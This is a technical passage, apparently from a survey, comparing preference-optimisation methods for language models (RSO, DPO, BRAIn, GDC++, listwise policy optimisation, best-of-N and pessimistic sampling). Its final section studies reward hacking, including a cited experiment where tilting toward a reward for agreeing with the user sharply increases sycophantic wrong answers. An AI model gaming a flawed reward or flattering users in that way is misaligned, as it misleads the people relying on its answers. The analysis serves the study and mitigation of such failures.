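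[r(x,y) − r(x,y′)] − [h(y) − h(y′)],

where y comes from the target and y′ from the trained model. Errors in the implied rewards therefore matter most for outputs that one of the two distributions often produces. Accepted outputs cover the first of these but not necessarily the second.

The training pairs also need to include some bad outputs. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, a 2026 paper, gives an example with three possible actions, where the best makes up 93% of the data and the others 4% and 3%. DPO does poorly because it has too few comparisons to learn how bad the other two are. Pairs drawn from a sharply tilted target could likewise include too few bad outputs.

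Shi and colleagues also ask which pairs make training fastest. They assume exact gradients, rewards between 0 and 1, and a separate parameter for every output. With uniformly drawn pairs, the error in any reward difference is at most 0.588^T after T steps. Their best sampler mixes uniform pairs with lopsided ones, in which one output leans towards high reward and the other towards low reward. This lowers the bound to 0.5^(2^T − 1). After five steps, the two bounds are 0.07 and less than a billionth. The lopsided pairs compensate for the weaker gradient of one-sided comparisons. So in the theory that explains RSO's pairs, the best sampler doesn't draw both outputs from the target.

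The practical version uses the trained model's implied reward in place of the true one. After three rounds of training on a safety dataset, the trained model's outputs beat the reference model's 80.7% of the time, compared with 78.3% when both outputs in each training pair came from the current model. On a second dataset the figures were 84.4% and 83.5%, a gap within the variation between runs. Shi and colleagues used the same reward model to label the pairs and judge the wins, and they didn't test accepted outputs.

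### A model that cannot fit the target

The argument that pair frequencies don't matter assumes that the trained model can represent the tilted distribution. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) show in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that when it can't, DPO finds the best fit the model can represent, and the pair frequencies determine which errors count most.

Their example has three answers with rewards 2, 3 and 1, and a reference model that gives each a probability of 1/3. The trained model has a single parameter θ, and its probabilities are proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. Suppose nearly all pairs compare the first answer with the third. The first usually wins, so training raises θ, which also lowers the probability of the second answer, the best one.

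Gopalan and colleagues prove the failure for large β, but simple arithmetic shows it at β = 1 too. Even with unlimited data and labels that follow the true preferences, the best answer's probability falls from 0.33 to 0.09, and the average reward falls from 2 to 1.85. Most pairs drawn from the tilted distribution would include the best answer, and training on them would raise its probability to 0.52. This is an argument for RSO, though the best θ for the objective J gives that answer a probability of 0.67.

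Even in language models with billions of parameters, different outputs share parameters. When Kim and colleagues took one training step on a single pair, the probability of an answer similar to the winner also rose. When they used many pairs, the probabilities of many winners fell. Gopalan and colleagues' own remedy keeps the pairs unchanged and adds auxiliary variables to the loss to absorb the part of the reward that the model can't express.

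### Good winners and suitable samples

Later experiments suggest a simpler explanation for RSO's gains, which is that they come mostly from better winners. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on pairs whose quality they controlled with a reward model. On UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, they kept the worst answer as the loser and improved the winner in four steps. The length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general instruction following, rose from 25.8% to 36.5%. When they kept the best answer as the winner and varied the loser, the win rate stayed between 33.6% and 36.5%.

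The acceptance step and the tournaments both improve the winning outputs, so this account fits the 64-candidate control. It also suggests that the exact proportions among accepted outputs matter little.

However, a model doesn't always gain more from training on its own samples than on fixed answers. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM Alignment?*, using fixed answers from UltraFeedback and labelling both sets with the same preference model. For Llama-3, one round of training added 9.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 with its own samples and 3.1 with the fixed answers. For Zephyr, a weaker starting model, its own samples added 5.6 points and the fixed answers added 12.7. After a first round on the fixed answers, a second round added 12.5 points with Zephyr's own samples and 3.0 with the fixed answers.

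Sun and colleagues conclude that models first need diverse pairs and later good ones. For RSO, this means the reference model must already be good enough.

### Reweighting existing pairs

Training can also use weighting instead of rejection sampling. Pairs drawn from the reference model can replace pairs from the target if training multiplies each pair's loss by w(y₁)w(y₂). In the toy case, a pair of C and D has a weight of 12.6, the ratio of its frequency under the target to its frequency under the reference model. Products of weights are more uneven than single weights, so the effective sample size is about 14% of the number of pairs, compared with 38% for single outputs.

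Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, a NeurIPS paper, reweight existing pairs in this way but aim at a different distribution. Their weight is

[π(y_w|x)/p(y_w|x)] × [π(y_l|x)/p(y_l|x)],

where π is the model in its current state. The weighted pairs therefore imitate fresh samples from the model being trained, not from the tilted distribution.

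Their reason is that DPO's built-in penalty weakens during training. Near the start, the loss roughly rewards a larger Δ and penalises Δ². If the pairs come from the current model, the gradient of that penalty matches the gradient of the KL divergence from the reference model. With fixed pairs, the gradients stop matching once the model has moved away, and the model can shift probability to outputs that nobody has compared.

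The weights are products over all the tokens of two texts, so they need a cap. Nguyen and colleagues describe clipping them to a maximum, although the printed formula takes the larger of the weight and the threshold, which would set a minimum instead. In a test on TL;DR summaries with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the best threshold was about 2.7.

At β = 0.01, where the penalty is weak, DPO and most of its variants peaked after 30–40% of the training data and then got worse. The weighted version kept improving or stayed level. On Anthropic's dialogue data, GPT-4 preferred the weighted version's answers to the dataset's winning answers 74.0% of the time, compared with 71.1% for DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, the weighted version scored 6.3%, compared with 5.8% for DPO and 6.9% for χPO, a rival method.

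The average ratio π/p over the dataset fell during training. This ratio always averages 1 under the reference model, so the fall suggests that the trained model was moving towards outputs the dataset lacked. Nguyen and colleagues don't rescale the weights to a fixed total, so the updates shrank and training in effect stopped early, which they consider an advantage. Stopping early limits the damage from missing outputs, but the dataset still has no comparisons for them.

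### Selection in recent recipes

Recent recipes tend to select pairs by rank. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual online form of DPO as drawing several outputs from the current model at every step and pairing the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring. *OffSeeker* (2026), which trains research agents, pairs each of the two best attempts at a task with each of the two worst, producing about 21,000 pairs. Pan and colleagues list "rejection sampling" among the common techniques, but they also use the term to mean selection by rank. *Ada-RS*, however, keeps random acceptance.

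Shi and colleagues point out that best-and-worst pairs roughly match the lopsided half of their fast sampler, so the practice has some theoretical support.

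## BRAIn: training a model to match the tilted distribution

Whereas RSO trains on pairs of accepted outputs, BRAIn keeps every candidate in the pool, gives each an importance weight, and trains the model until its relative probabilities for the candidates match those weights. The name stands for Bayesian Reward-conditioned Amortized Inference. "Amortized" means the sampling work happens during training, so ordinary samples from the finished model can approximate the target distribution.

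### From a divergence to a weighted log-likelihood

Maximising the objective J means minimising KL(π ‖ π*), an average over outputs of the trained model π. Pandey and colleagues minimise the divergence in the other direction:

KL(π* ‖ π) = E_π*[log π*(y|x)] − E_π*[log π(y|x)].

Only the last term depends on π, so the task is to maximise E_π*[log π(y|x)]. This is maximum likelihood, the usual way of training a language model, with samples from the target as the training text. Drawing those samples takes a lot of compute, so importance sampling replaces them with samples from a proposal q, weighted by w(y), and the objective becomes E_q[w(y) log π(y|x)].

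For a single output y, the gradient ∇ log π(y|x) is the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters raises log π(y|x) fastest. A pool of n candidates gives n gradients, and each training update multiplies every gradient by a coefficient and adds the results. BRAIn and its predecessors differ mainly in how they set these coefficients.

### DPG, GDC and GDC++

Parshakova, Andreoli and Dymetman (2019), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models*, introduced the weighted gradient for text-like sequences as Distributional Policy Gradient (DPG). The coefficient is w(yᵢ)/n, apart from a constant factor Z that only changes the step size. They first drew the candidates from the model in training, but this version had difficulty converging, probably because the proposal changed at every step. The version they kept draws from a frozen copy and replaces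 it only when the current model predicts held-out data better than the copy does.

DPG was tested on random binary strings of length 30 that had to contain a fixed pattern. Rejection sampling was feasible there, so models could also be trained on exact draws from the target. Models trained each way predicted test strings about equally well, with average cross-entropies within 2% of each other.

*A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) applied the method to GPT-2. Its approach, Generation with Distributional Control (GDC), can impose conditions on the whole distribution, for example that half of all outputs mention a woman. GDC replaces the proposal with the current model when the current model is closer to the target, as measured by estimated KL divergence.

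The gradients in DPG and GDC are very noisy. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, reduced the noise with a baseline, a standard device in reinforcement learning. It relies on the fact that the gradient of log π averages to zero over the model's own outputs:

E_π[∇ log π(y|x)] = Σ_y ∇π(y|x) = ∇ Σ_y π(y|x) = ∇1 = 0.

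When the candidates come from q, the same average is E_q[(π/q) ∇ log π], so it is also zero. Subtracting it leaves the expected gradient unchanged and turns the coefficient into [w(yᵢ) − π(yᵢ|x)/q(yᵢ|x)]/n. This version is called GDC++. In one task, GPT-2 was trained to use the word "amazing", which normally appears in one in ten thousand of its texts. With batches of 256, half of the outputs contained the word after a million samples of GDC++ training, while GDC never reached that rate.

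In practice, GDC++ uses unnormalised weights, so its baseline contains Z. This is a small problem in Korbak and colleagues' experiments, where each task has a single target and the program can average its estimate of Z over all of training. In alignment, every prompt has its own Z(x), and the program may have only a few dozen candidates from which to estimate it.

### Why positive weights are not enough

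SNIS avoids computing Z(x) by using the normalised weights ŵᵢ as coefficients. However, these weights are all positive, so even the gradients of bad answers are added.

A model's probabilities must sum to one, so raising some outputs lowers others. In the toy case, this is enough to correct the bad outputs. With the pool AAAABBCD and a separate adjustable score for each output, A holds 0.108 of the weight but has a probability of 0.5 under the reference model, so the update lowers A's probability. A real pool is a tiny fraction of the possible texts, and each candidate's probability is close to zero, so the update raises the probability of every candidate and lowers that of texts nobody sampled. These movements average out over many pools, but each step is mostly noise. For instance, if all the candidates have the same reward, the pool contains no information about which is better, but SNIS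 still pushes the model towards all of them.

The bias of SNIS causes a second problem. The expected objective is the average of log π(y|x) over outputs that SIR would return from such a pool, so a flexible enough model learns SIR's output distribution instead of the target. With pools of eight from the reference model, it would return D with probability 0.194 instead of 0.293.

### The self-normalised baseline

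Pandey and colleagues normalise the baseline in the same way as the weights. They give each candidate a second weight, which compares the proposal with the trained model instead of the target:

b̂ᵢ = [π(yᵢ|x)/q(yᵢ|x)] / Σⱼ [π(yⱼ|x)/q(yⱼ|x)].

The BRAIn update is then

Σᵢ (ŵᵢ − b̂ᵢ) ∇ log π(yᵢ|x).

Training raises a candidate's probability if its share of the pool is larger under the target than under the model, and lowers it if its share is smaller.

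At the start of training the model, the proposal and the reference model are all the same, so b̂ᵢ is 1/8 for every candidate in a pool of eight. For the pool AAAABBCD with β = 1, the coefficients per copy are:

| Output | Copies | SNIS alone | GDC++ with the true Z | BRAIn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.027 | −0.089 | −0.098 |
| B | 2 | 0.074 | −0.026 | −0.051 |
| C | 1 | 0.200 | 0.144 | 0.075 |
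| D | 1 | 0.544 | 0.607 | 0.419 |
| Sum over the pool | 8 | 1 | 0.346 | 0 |

BRAIn's coefficients sum to zero in every pool because both sets of weights sum to one, whereas GDC++'s coefficients sum to zero only on average. GDC++ therefore pushes the probabilities of the sampled outputs up as a group when the pool contains a D and down when it doesn't. For example, its coefficients sum to −0.287 in the pool AAAABBBC, which lacks D.

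The effect on the noise is easy to calculate for large pools drawn from the reference model, again with a separate score for each output. The table gives the total variance of the gradient multiplied by the number of candidates:

| Method | Model still equal to the reference model | Model equal to the target |
|---|---|---|
| GDC, true Z | 2.85 | 1.80 |
| SNIS alone | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| GDC++, true Z | 1.59 | 0 |
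| BRAIn | 0.97 | 0 |

Once the model equals the target, ŵᵢ and b̂ᵢ are equal in every pool, so the BRAIn update is zero. SNIS alone would keep moving the model in a direction determined by the latest pool.

This subtraction uses a control variate, a quantity with a known average that one subtracts in the hope that its random errors resemble those of the estimate, though they may not. It is not Rao-Blackwellisation, because it doesn't replace anything random by its conditional expectation. Pandey and colleagues measured the variance in a small test where the target is a normal distribution with mean 0, the model has mean 1, both have standard deviation 1, and the proposal's mean lies somewhere between. If the candidates come from the model, the variances per candidate in large pools work out at 12.6 for GDC, 9.6 for GDC++ and 4.4 for BRAIn. If they come from the target itself, GDC has a variance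 of 1.0 and the other two have 4.4, because the candidates need no correction and the baseline only adds noise.

The normalised baseline isn't exactly unbiased either. For ordinary policy gradients, *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) explains that a baseline doesn't change the expected gradient if it is independent of the output it applies to. BRAIn's weight b̂ᵢ depends on yᵢ whenever the model differs from the proposal. So BRAIn doesn't follow the exact gradient of KL(π* ‖ π), and it needs a separate argument to show that training still leads the model to π*.

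### An objective with the right minimum

For a given pool, ŵ and b̂ are two probability distributions over the same n candidates. Pandey and colleagues take the KL divergence between them and average it over pools drawn from q:

Dₙ = E[ Σᵢ ŵᵢ log(ŵᵢ/b̂ᵢ) ].

They prove that the BRAIn update is an unbiased estimate of −∇Dₙ. The target weights don't depend on the model's parameters and q is frozen, so only log b̂ᵢ contributes to the gradient. Write it out:

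log b̂ᵢ = log π(yᵢ|x) − log q(yᵢ|x) − log Σⱼ [π(yⱼ|x)/q(yⱼ|x)].

The first term has gradient ∇ log π(yᵢ|x), and the second has none. For the third, the gradient of π/q is (π/q) ∇ log π, so the gradient of the log of the sum is Σⱼ b̂ⱼ ∇ log π(yⱼ|x). Multiplying by ŵᵢ and adding over i, with Σᵢ ŵᵢ = 1, gives

Σᵢ ŵᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ|x) − Σⱼ b̂ⱼ ∇ log π(yⱼ|x),

which is the BRAIn update. (One line of the published proof has a stray factor that the next line drops, so the result stands.)

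Dₙ is smallest at the target. It is never negative, and it is zero when π = π* because the two sets of weights are then identical. If π differs from π*, some output y₊ must be more likely under the target than under the model, and some output y₋ must be less likely, because both distributions sum to one. A pool could contain one copy of y₊ and n − 1 copies of y₋. In this pool, y₊ has a larger share of the weight under the target than under the model, so the divergence is positive. If q can produce both outputs, this pool has a positive probability of occurring, so Dₙ is positive too.

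The bias of SNIS therefore doesn't change the optimum. A small pool estimates D's probability poorly, but it gives the exact ratio of D's target probability to C's, and BRAIn trains the model only to reproduce such ratios. In the toy case, D's probability at the minimum is 0.293 even with pools of two. Larger pools make the gradient less noisy without moving the minimum. If every output has its own score, Dₙ is also convex in the scores, so training can't get stuck at another minimum.

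### What the theorem leaves out

A pool of one candidate teaches nothing, because ŵ and b̂ are then both 1 and the update is zero.

The proposal q also has to cover the target, so Pandey and colleagues assume that q can produce every output the trained model can, and that the trained model can produce every output the reference model can. As with DPO, if q could never produce D, training would determine only the proportions among A, B and C.

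Finite data creates the same gap. Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR*, calculate its size when a model learns only from a stored set of outputs. Even the best distribution over that set falls short of the maximum of J by β log(1/s), where s is the total probability the target gives to the stored outputs, so more passes over the same outputs can't close the gap. A stored set without D has s = 0.707, which makes the gap 0.347 out of the attainable 1.232.

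The third condition is that the model can represent the target distribution. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) makes this precise for models whose log-probabilities are, up to normalisation, linear functions of fixed features of the prompt and output. If the reference model belongs to this class, the tilted distribution also belongs to it if and only if the reward is a linear function of the same features plus a constant for each prompt.

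When the target lies outside the model class, the model that minimises Dₙ depends on the proposal and the pool size. In the three-answer example by Gopalan and colleagues, the trained model has a single parameter θ, and the target at β = 1 gives the best answer a probability of 0.665. Minimising Dₙ with pairs from the reference model gives that answer a probability of 0.48, and very large pools give 0.57, while the best θ for the objective J gives about two thirds. For a restricted model, more candidates can therefore change both the noise and the model that minimises Dₙ, and no pool size is guaranteed to give the best model as measured by J.

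### DPO as the case of two candidates

Take two candidates from the reference model, so that q = p. The model's weight for the first is

b̂₁ = [π(y₁|x)/p(y₁|x)] / [π(y₁|x)/p(y₁|x) + π(y₂|x)/p(y₂|x)] = σ(Δ),

where Δ is the difference between the two log-ratios log(π/p), as in the DPO loss. The target weights are a softmax over the two rewards. Now replace them with a hard choice, giving weight 1 to the candidate with the higher reward, say y₁, and 0 to the other. The divergence within the pool reduces to

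−log b̂₁ = −log σ(Δ).

This is the loss of DPO-sft, Pandey and colleagues' name for DPO trained on reference-model samples that a reward model has labelled. They describe the match as exact, and it holds when DPO's own parameter γ, which multiplies Δ, equals 1.

A hard choice gives the higher-reward output a weight of 1, which discards the size of the reward difference. For the pair C and D at β = 1, BRAIn gives D a weight of 0.731, so training on the pair stops when the model's odds of D against C match the target's. With a weight of 1, training would keep raising those odds indefinitely.

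A middle option is to draw the label at random, so that it favours D with probability 0.731. Averaging the DPO gradient over that draw, with the pair held fixed, gives the two-candidate BRAIn gradient. This averaging, unlike the baseline, is a true Rao-Blackwellisation. It removes label noise, much as SNIS removes the noise of accept-or-reject decisions.

### The algorithm

BRAIn starts with the proposal q and the trained model π both equal to the reference model. Each round then works as follows:

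1. Pick m prompts at random and draw n candidates for each from q.
2. Store each candidate with its reward, its log-probabilities under p and q, and its target weight ŵᵢ. Add the new pools to those from earlier rounds.
3. Make k updates. For each, take a random batch of stored prompts, compute b̂ᵢ from the current model and the stored log-probabilities, and move along Σᵢ (ŵᵢ − b̂ᵢ) ∇ log π(yᵢ|x).
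4. Replace q with a copy of the current model.

In step 3, the program has to treat ŵᵢ − b̂ᵢ as a constant, because automatic differentiation through b̂ᵢ would add a term that isn't part of the gradient of Dₙ.

Old pools stay usable because the store records each candidate's probability under the proposal that produced it. The refresh in step 4 brings better candidates as the model improves. BRAIn replaces the proposal every round, whereas DPG and GDC replace it only after checking that the new one is better.

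The refresh doesn't change the target, because the weight of each new candidate includes the factor p(y|x)/q(y|x), which corrects for sampling from q instead of the original reference model p. Without that factor, each round would tilt a distribution that was already tilted. In the toy case, the target after two such rounds at β = 1 would be the one for β = 0.5, and after ten it would be the one for β = 0.1, which puts almost all its probability on D.

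Pandey and colleagues ran 40 rounds of 250 updates, with four prompts and 32 candidates per prompt in each batch, and β = 1. They also averaged the log-probabilities over the tokens of each output, so the weights are not true importance ratios. If the averaging applies to the model's own weights as well, it also moves the minimum. For outputs of T tokens, the two sets of weights then agree when

(1/T) log[π(y|x)/p(y|x)] = r(x,y)/β + constant,

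so the distribution being matched is p(y|x) exp(T r(x,y)/β), rescaled. For 50-token summaries, a nominal β of 1 would act like 0.02. Training for 10,000 steps probably stops far short of such an extreme target. Still, the experiments test a method inspired by the theorem more than the theorem itself.

### The 2024 experiments

The first task was dialogue on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and a reward model based on GPT-J. The second was TL;DR summarisation. Pandey and colleagues measured how often a model's output beat the dataset's own answer, according to the reward model used in training and, separately, Mixtral-8x7B, another language model. DPO was trained on the human comparisons. DPO-sft, RSO and BRAIn each used 32 samples per prompt, which DPO-sft and RSO split into 16 pairs and BRAIn kept as a single group.

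| Win rate (%) | DPO | DPO-sft | RSO | BRAIn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, training reward model | 54.60 | 87.37 | 84.59 | 95.40 |
| Dialogue, Mixtral | 67.02 | 66.68 | 67.22 | 74.36 |
| TL;DR, training reward model | 86.72 | 90.86 | 91.24 | 95.21 |
| TL;DR, Mixtral | 60.26 | 60.55 | 60.41 | 64.74 |

The Mixtral figures have 95% margins of error of about 1.2 points, so BRAIn's lead is clear, but the other three are not clearly different from each other. In direct comparisons on 500 dialogue prompts, GPT-4 preferred BRAIn to RSO 44.2% of the time and RSO to BRAIn 20.3% of the time. On 500 TL;DR posts, the figures were 45.1% and 37.3%. The 7.8-point gap on TL;DR has a standard error of about 4 points, so it is weaker evidence.

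RSO does worse here than Liu and colleagues' results would suggest, since they found that accepted samples beat plain ones on both tasks. The BRAIn paper doesn't give the size of the pool from which RSO chose its 32 outputs. If the pool had only 32 candidates, the sampler would have returned all of them, making RSO the same method as DPO-sft. It is therefore hard to tell how much of BRAIn's advantage would remain if RSO chose its usual eight outputs out of 64.

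The paper's ablation is more informative, because it turns DPO-sft into BRAIn one change at a time on the dialogue task:

| Method | Training reward model | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|
| DPO-sft | 87.37 | 66.68 |
| Soft weights instead of a hard winner | 89.21 | 69.28 |
| One group of 32 instead of 16 pairs | 93.30 | 73.89 |
| Refreshed proposal (BRAIn) | 95.40 | 74.36 |

Comparing all 32 outputs at once gives the largest gain by either measure. Refreshing the samples during training adds 2.1 points as measured by the training reward model, but only 0.5 as measured by Mixtral, which is within the margin of error. A fixed set of reference-model samples therefore gives nearly all of the improvement measured by Mixtral.

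The baseline matters far more than any of these changes. Removing it cut the win rate, as judged by the training reward model, from 95.2% to 61.1% on TL;DR and from 95.4% to 58.3% on dialogue. Keeping the baseline but not normalising its weights was hardly better, at 61.4% and 59.1%.

Pandey and colleagues also varied the number of candidates from 2 to 32. BRAIn improved up to 8 and then levelled off, while DPO-sft kept improving slowly. One would expect a plateau if extra candidates mainly reduce noise, though this test used only the training reward model, on which BRAIn already scored well for most prompts. Finally, they compared the average reward at equal KL divergence from the reference model, for several values of β. BRAIn's reward was much higher, and DPO-sft never reached it however low they set β.

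### The same coefficient in 2026

Similar updates appeared in 2026 in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks each answer. The common method there is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It draws a group of answers to each question, and each answer's coefficient is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

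Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Listwise Policy Optimization*, form a softmax of the rewards over the group and minimise the KL divergence from it to the model's own normalised weights. This gives the same coefficient as BRAIn, which they don't cite. They also show that when the answers come from the current model, the GRPO update (before clipping) is the gradient of a KL divergence in the opposite direction, towards a softmax of the scaled rewards. Their method had higher average accuracy than the matching group-based baseline in 13 of 15 comparisons, on tasks in logic, mathematics, programming and geometry. In tests with groups of 2 to 32 answers, the advantage was largest for small groups.

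They repeated what amounts to BRAIn's central ablation by training a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics with only the target weights as coefficients. The model did far worse, which supports the earlier result with a different kind of reward.

However, they drop the penalty for leaving the reference model and, in each round, tilt the latest version of the trained model instead of the reference model, so the target keeps moving towards the highest reward. The refreshed version of the method by Shu and colleagues moves its target in the same way. The basic version keeps the tilted reference model as its target and uses a single stored set of reference-model outputs. It trains on the weights exp(r/β)/Z with no baseline, much as Jiao and colleagues proposed. In single runs with Qwen models, these weights worked better than weighting by the raw reward, and refreshing the samples improved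 results.

*Target Policy Optimization* (Kaddour, 2026) also fits the model to a tilted distribution over the group, and its update also vanishes when the two match. But it computes the weights from the answers' raw probabilities instead of their ratios to the proposal, which can be a drawback for long texts. If one answer has a log-probability of −80 and another −100, the first starts with nearly 500 million times the weight of the second, and a moderate difference in reward can't offset that.

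Kaddour found the largest gains where rewards were rare. On a task that rewarded a small network only for producing a perfect ten-symbol sequence, the new method had an error rate of 7.4%, against 50.4% for GRPO. On grade-school mathematics, both methods ended at about 85–87% accuracy. On a graph-colouring task with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, GRPO stayed near zero, while the new method reached a score of about 0.96. When all the answers in a fresh group fail, the new method's first update leaves the model unchanged because their rewards are equal. BRAIn behaves this way only until its first refresh. After that, its target weights contain the factor p(y|x)/q(y|x), so a group with equal rewards moves the model back towards the reference model.

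## What accurate sampling does when the reward model is wrong

The error measured so far is sampling error, the distance between a method's outputs and the tilted distribution. Reward error is the distance between the tilted distribution and what people want. More candidates and better samplers reduce sampling error but don't change reward error, and sometimes expose it.

### When D's reward is a mistake

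Suppose the reward model gives D a reward of 3 but its true reward is 0, while the rewards of A, B and C are correct. The target at β = 1 still gives D a probability of 0.293. SIR returns D with probability 0.194 from a pool of eight and 0.278 from a pool of 64, so here the better approximation returns the bad answer more often. The table shows the average true reward for best-of-N and for Uniform Race, the most accurate of the fixed-budget samplers:

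| Candidates | D under best-of-N | True reward | D under Uniform Race | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.60 | 0.050 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 0.265 | 1.19 | 0.198 | 0.97 |
| 16 | 0.560 | 0.85 | 0.278 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 0.962 | 0.08 | 0.293 | 0.88 |

Both methods improve at first, because B and C replace A, and then get worse as D becomes common. Researchers call this decline reward hacking, because the reward model's errors give the outputs high scores. Best-of-N eventually returns D every time. Uniform Race levels off at 0.88, the true reward of the target.

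A small pool protects against D only because D is often not in it. D would be absent just as often if its reward of 3 were correct, so a developer can't count a small pool as a safety measure.

Reward hacking also occurs with no sampling error at all. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, had a language model answer trivia questions after a user suggested a wrong answer. The model could choose only between the correct answer and the user's, so they could compute the tilted distribution exactly. The same model, prompted to reward agreement with the user, also supplied the reward. The original model was wrong 3.1% of the time. Tilting raised this to 6% at β = 1, 13% at 0.5, 38% at 0.25 and 90% at 0.125. (They write β for the reciprocal of the β used here.)

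### What β can and cannot repair

β works well as a statement of trust when the reward model's errors are spread evenly. Suppose the true reward and the error are independent and both normally distributed over the reference model's outputs, and the error accounts for a fraction κ of the variance of the measured reward. The best estimate of a true difference in reward is then 1 − κ times the measured difference. If β₀ would be the right temperature for a perfect reward model, the right one for this model is β₀/(1 − κ). A reward that is half noise calls for twice the temperature, and once β is set that way, an accurate sampler gives exactly the intended trade-off.

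D's error is different because it affects only one output. Under the target, D is exp(1/β)/3 times as likely as C, so no positive β can make D rarer relative to C than it is under the reference model. Raising β weakens the influence of C's correct reward as well as D's wrong one. The average true reward is 0.81 at β = 2 and 0.88 at β = 1, but at β = 0.5 it falls to 0.60, no better than under the reference model. The best β is close to 1. Correcting D's reward and keeping β = 1 would raise the average to 1.23. A moderate β also performed best in RSO's ablation, but such a test only finds the best compromise for a given reward model.

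### Why best-of-N can get worse as N grows

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* analyses the problem for a single prompt, where the true reward and the reward model's estimate both lie between 0 and R_max. It measures the reward model's error by ε², the mean squared difference between the two over outputs of the reference model. It evaluates a method by its regret, which is how far the method's average true reward falls below that of a better distribution, called the comparator. The comparator could be, for example, a distribution that returns only correct answers.

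The reference model also has to produce the comparator's outputs often enough. The paper calls this coverage and measures it by the comparator's average importance weight relative to the reference model, written ρ_c here. This is ρ from the finite-pool bounds, computed for the comparator instead of the tilted distribution. Every method has regret of at least ¼√(ρ_c ε²) on some problems, however many candidates it draws.

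Best-of-N has a simple weakness. It can multiply the probability of any output by up to N, so the mean squared reward error over its own outputs can be as large as Nε². A reward model that is accurate on typical outputs may therefore be badly wrong on selected ones. Up to constant factors, the regret of best-of-N is at most

R_max ρ_c log(R_max/ε)/N + √(Nε²).

The first term falls with N because a larger pool is more likely to contain a good answer, but the second rises because the pool is also more likely to contain an overrated one. The best N balances the two terms and gives a regret that scales as ε^(2/3), whereas the lower limit scales as ε. For ε = 0.001, these are 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring constants. The paper proves that on some problems no choice of N improves on the ε^(2/3) scaling.

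Best-of-N comes close to the limit if the comparator's largest weight is not much above its average weight. This happens when answers are either right or wrong and the comparator spreads its probability over the right ones in proportion to their probabilities under the reference model.

### Pessimistic sampling

The paper's alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, replaces the KL penalty with a χ² penalty, β times half the variance of the importance weights. The best distribution under this penalty is

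p(y|x) × max(0, (r(x,y) − λ)/β),

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. An output's weight now grows linearly with its reward instead of exponentially, and outputs with rewards below λ are excluded.

In the toy case with β = 0.5, λ is also 0.5, and A, B, C and D get probabilities of 0, 0.30, 0.45 and 0.25. The average reward model score is 1.95, and the average true reward is 1.20. The usual exponential tilt reaches the same score at β ≈ 0.84, but it returns D 36% of the time and its average true reward is only 0.87.

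The χ² penalty suits this problem because the average reward error under any distribution is at most √(ρε²), where ρ is that distribution's average weight. Penalising the variance of the weights therefore directly limits how large the error can be. The KL penalty doesn't limit it this way, and the paper notes that in some cases the exponential tilt fails to meet the guarantee below at any β.

To sample, the method draws N candidates, sorts them by reward and finds the λ for which their average weight is 1. It then applies fixed-budget rejection sampling to N fresh candidates, with (R_max − λ)/β as the threshold M, so the clipped-threshold analysis covers it. It needs only about R_max/β candidates, up to a logarithm, because the weights can't exceed roughly that value. The regret is then at most a constant times

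√(ρ_c ε²) + βρ_c + ε²/β.

With β = ε/√ρ_c, all three terms are equal and the bound matches the lower limit up to a constant. The bound still holds as N grows, so accuracy may fall with N if it started out better than the bound, but it can't fall below it. Choosing this β requires knowing ε and ρ_c, which a developer usually doesn't. The method also assumes that the reward model's mean squared error on ordinary outputs is small.

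The experiments used mathematics and science questions, four reward models and 20,000 stored answers per question. With Phi-3-Mini as the reference model, the paper compared best-of-8,192 with the pessimistic method at its best β. The pessimistic method had the higher average in 8 of 12 combinations of task and reward model, but many of the gaps were within the margin of error. The clearest gap was on grade-school mathematics with the weakest reward model, where best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6% and the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%. With the strongest reward model on the same task, best-of-N gained slightly more, 13.1% against 12.4%. The comparison favours the pessimistic method, because the paper tuned β but held N at a value where reward hacking is likely.

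Pessimism also has a drawback when the reward model is good. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) argues that it can stop a method from finding outstanding answers, and that the right amount of pessimism depends on both the reward model's accuracy and the distribution of the candidates' rewards.

### Is best-of-N really suboptimal?

A year later, one of the paper's authors, Adam Block, came to a more favourable view of best-of-N. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, note that tuned best-of-N had mostly done better than the pessimistic method in the earlier experiments, in either accuracy or number of samples. Their theorems don't contradict the earlier ones, because they measure different things:

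| | *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* | Sriraman and Block |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Average true reward | Win rate against the reference model |
| Reward error | Mean squared error, ε² | Share of output pairs ranked wrongly, ε_pw |
| Coverage | Comparator's average weight, ρ_c | Comparator's clipping loss, e(M) |
| Best-of-N with the best N | Suboptimal in general | Optimal up to a logarithm |
| Best-of-N with a very large N | Reward hacking | Reward hacking |

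Sriraman and Block argue that people usually train and test reward models on comparisons, so the size of a "true reward" may mean little. Like best-of-N, ε_pw depends only on the ranking of responses. In the toy case, raising D's mistaken reward from 3 to 30 raises ε² from 0.45 to 45 but leaves ε_pw at 0.07.

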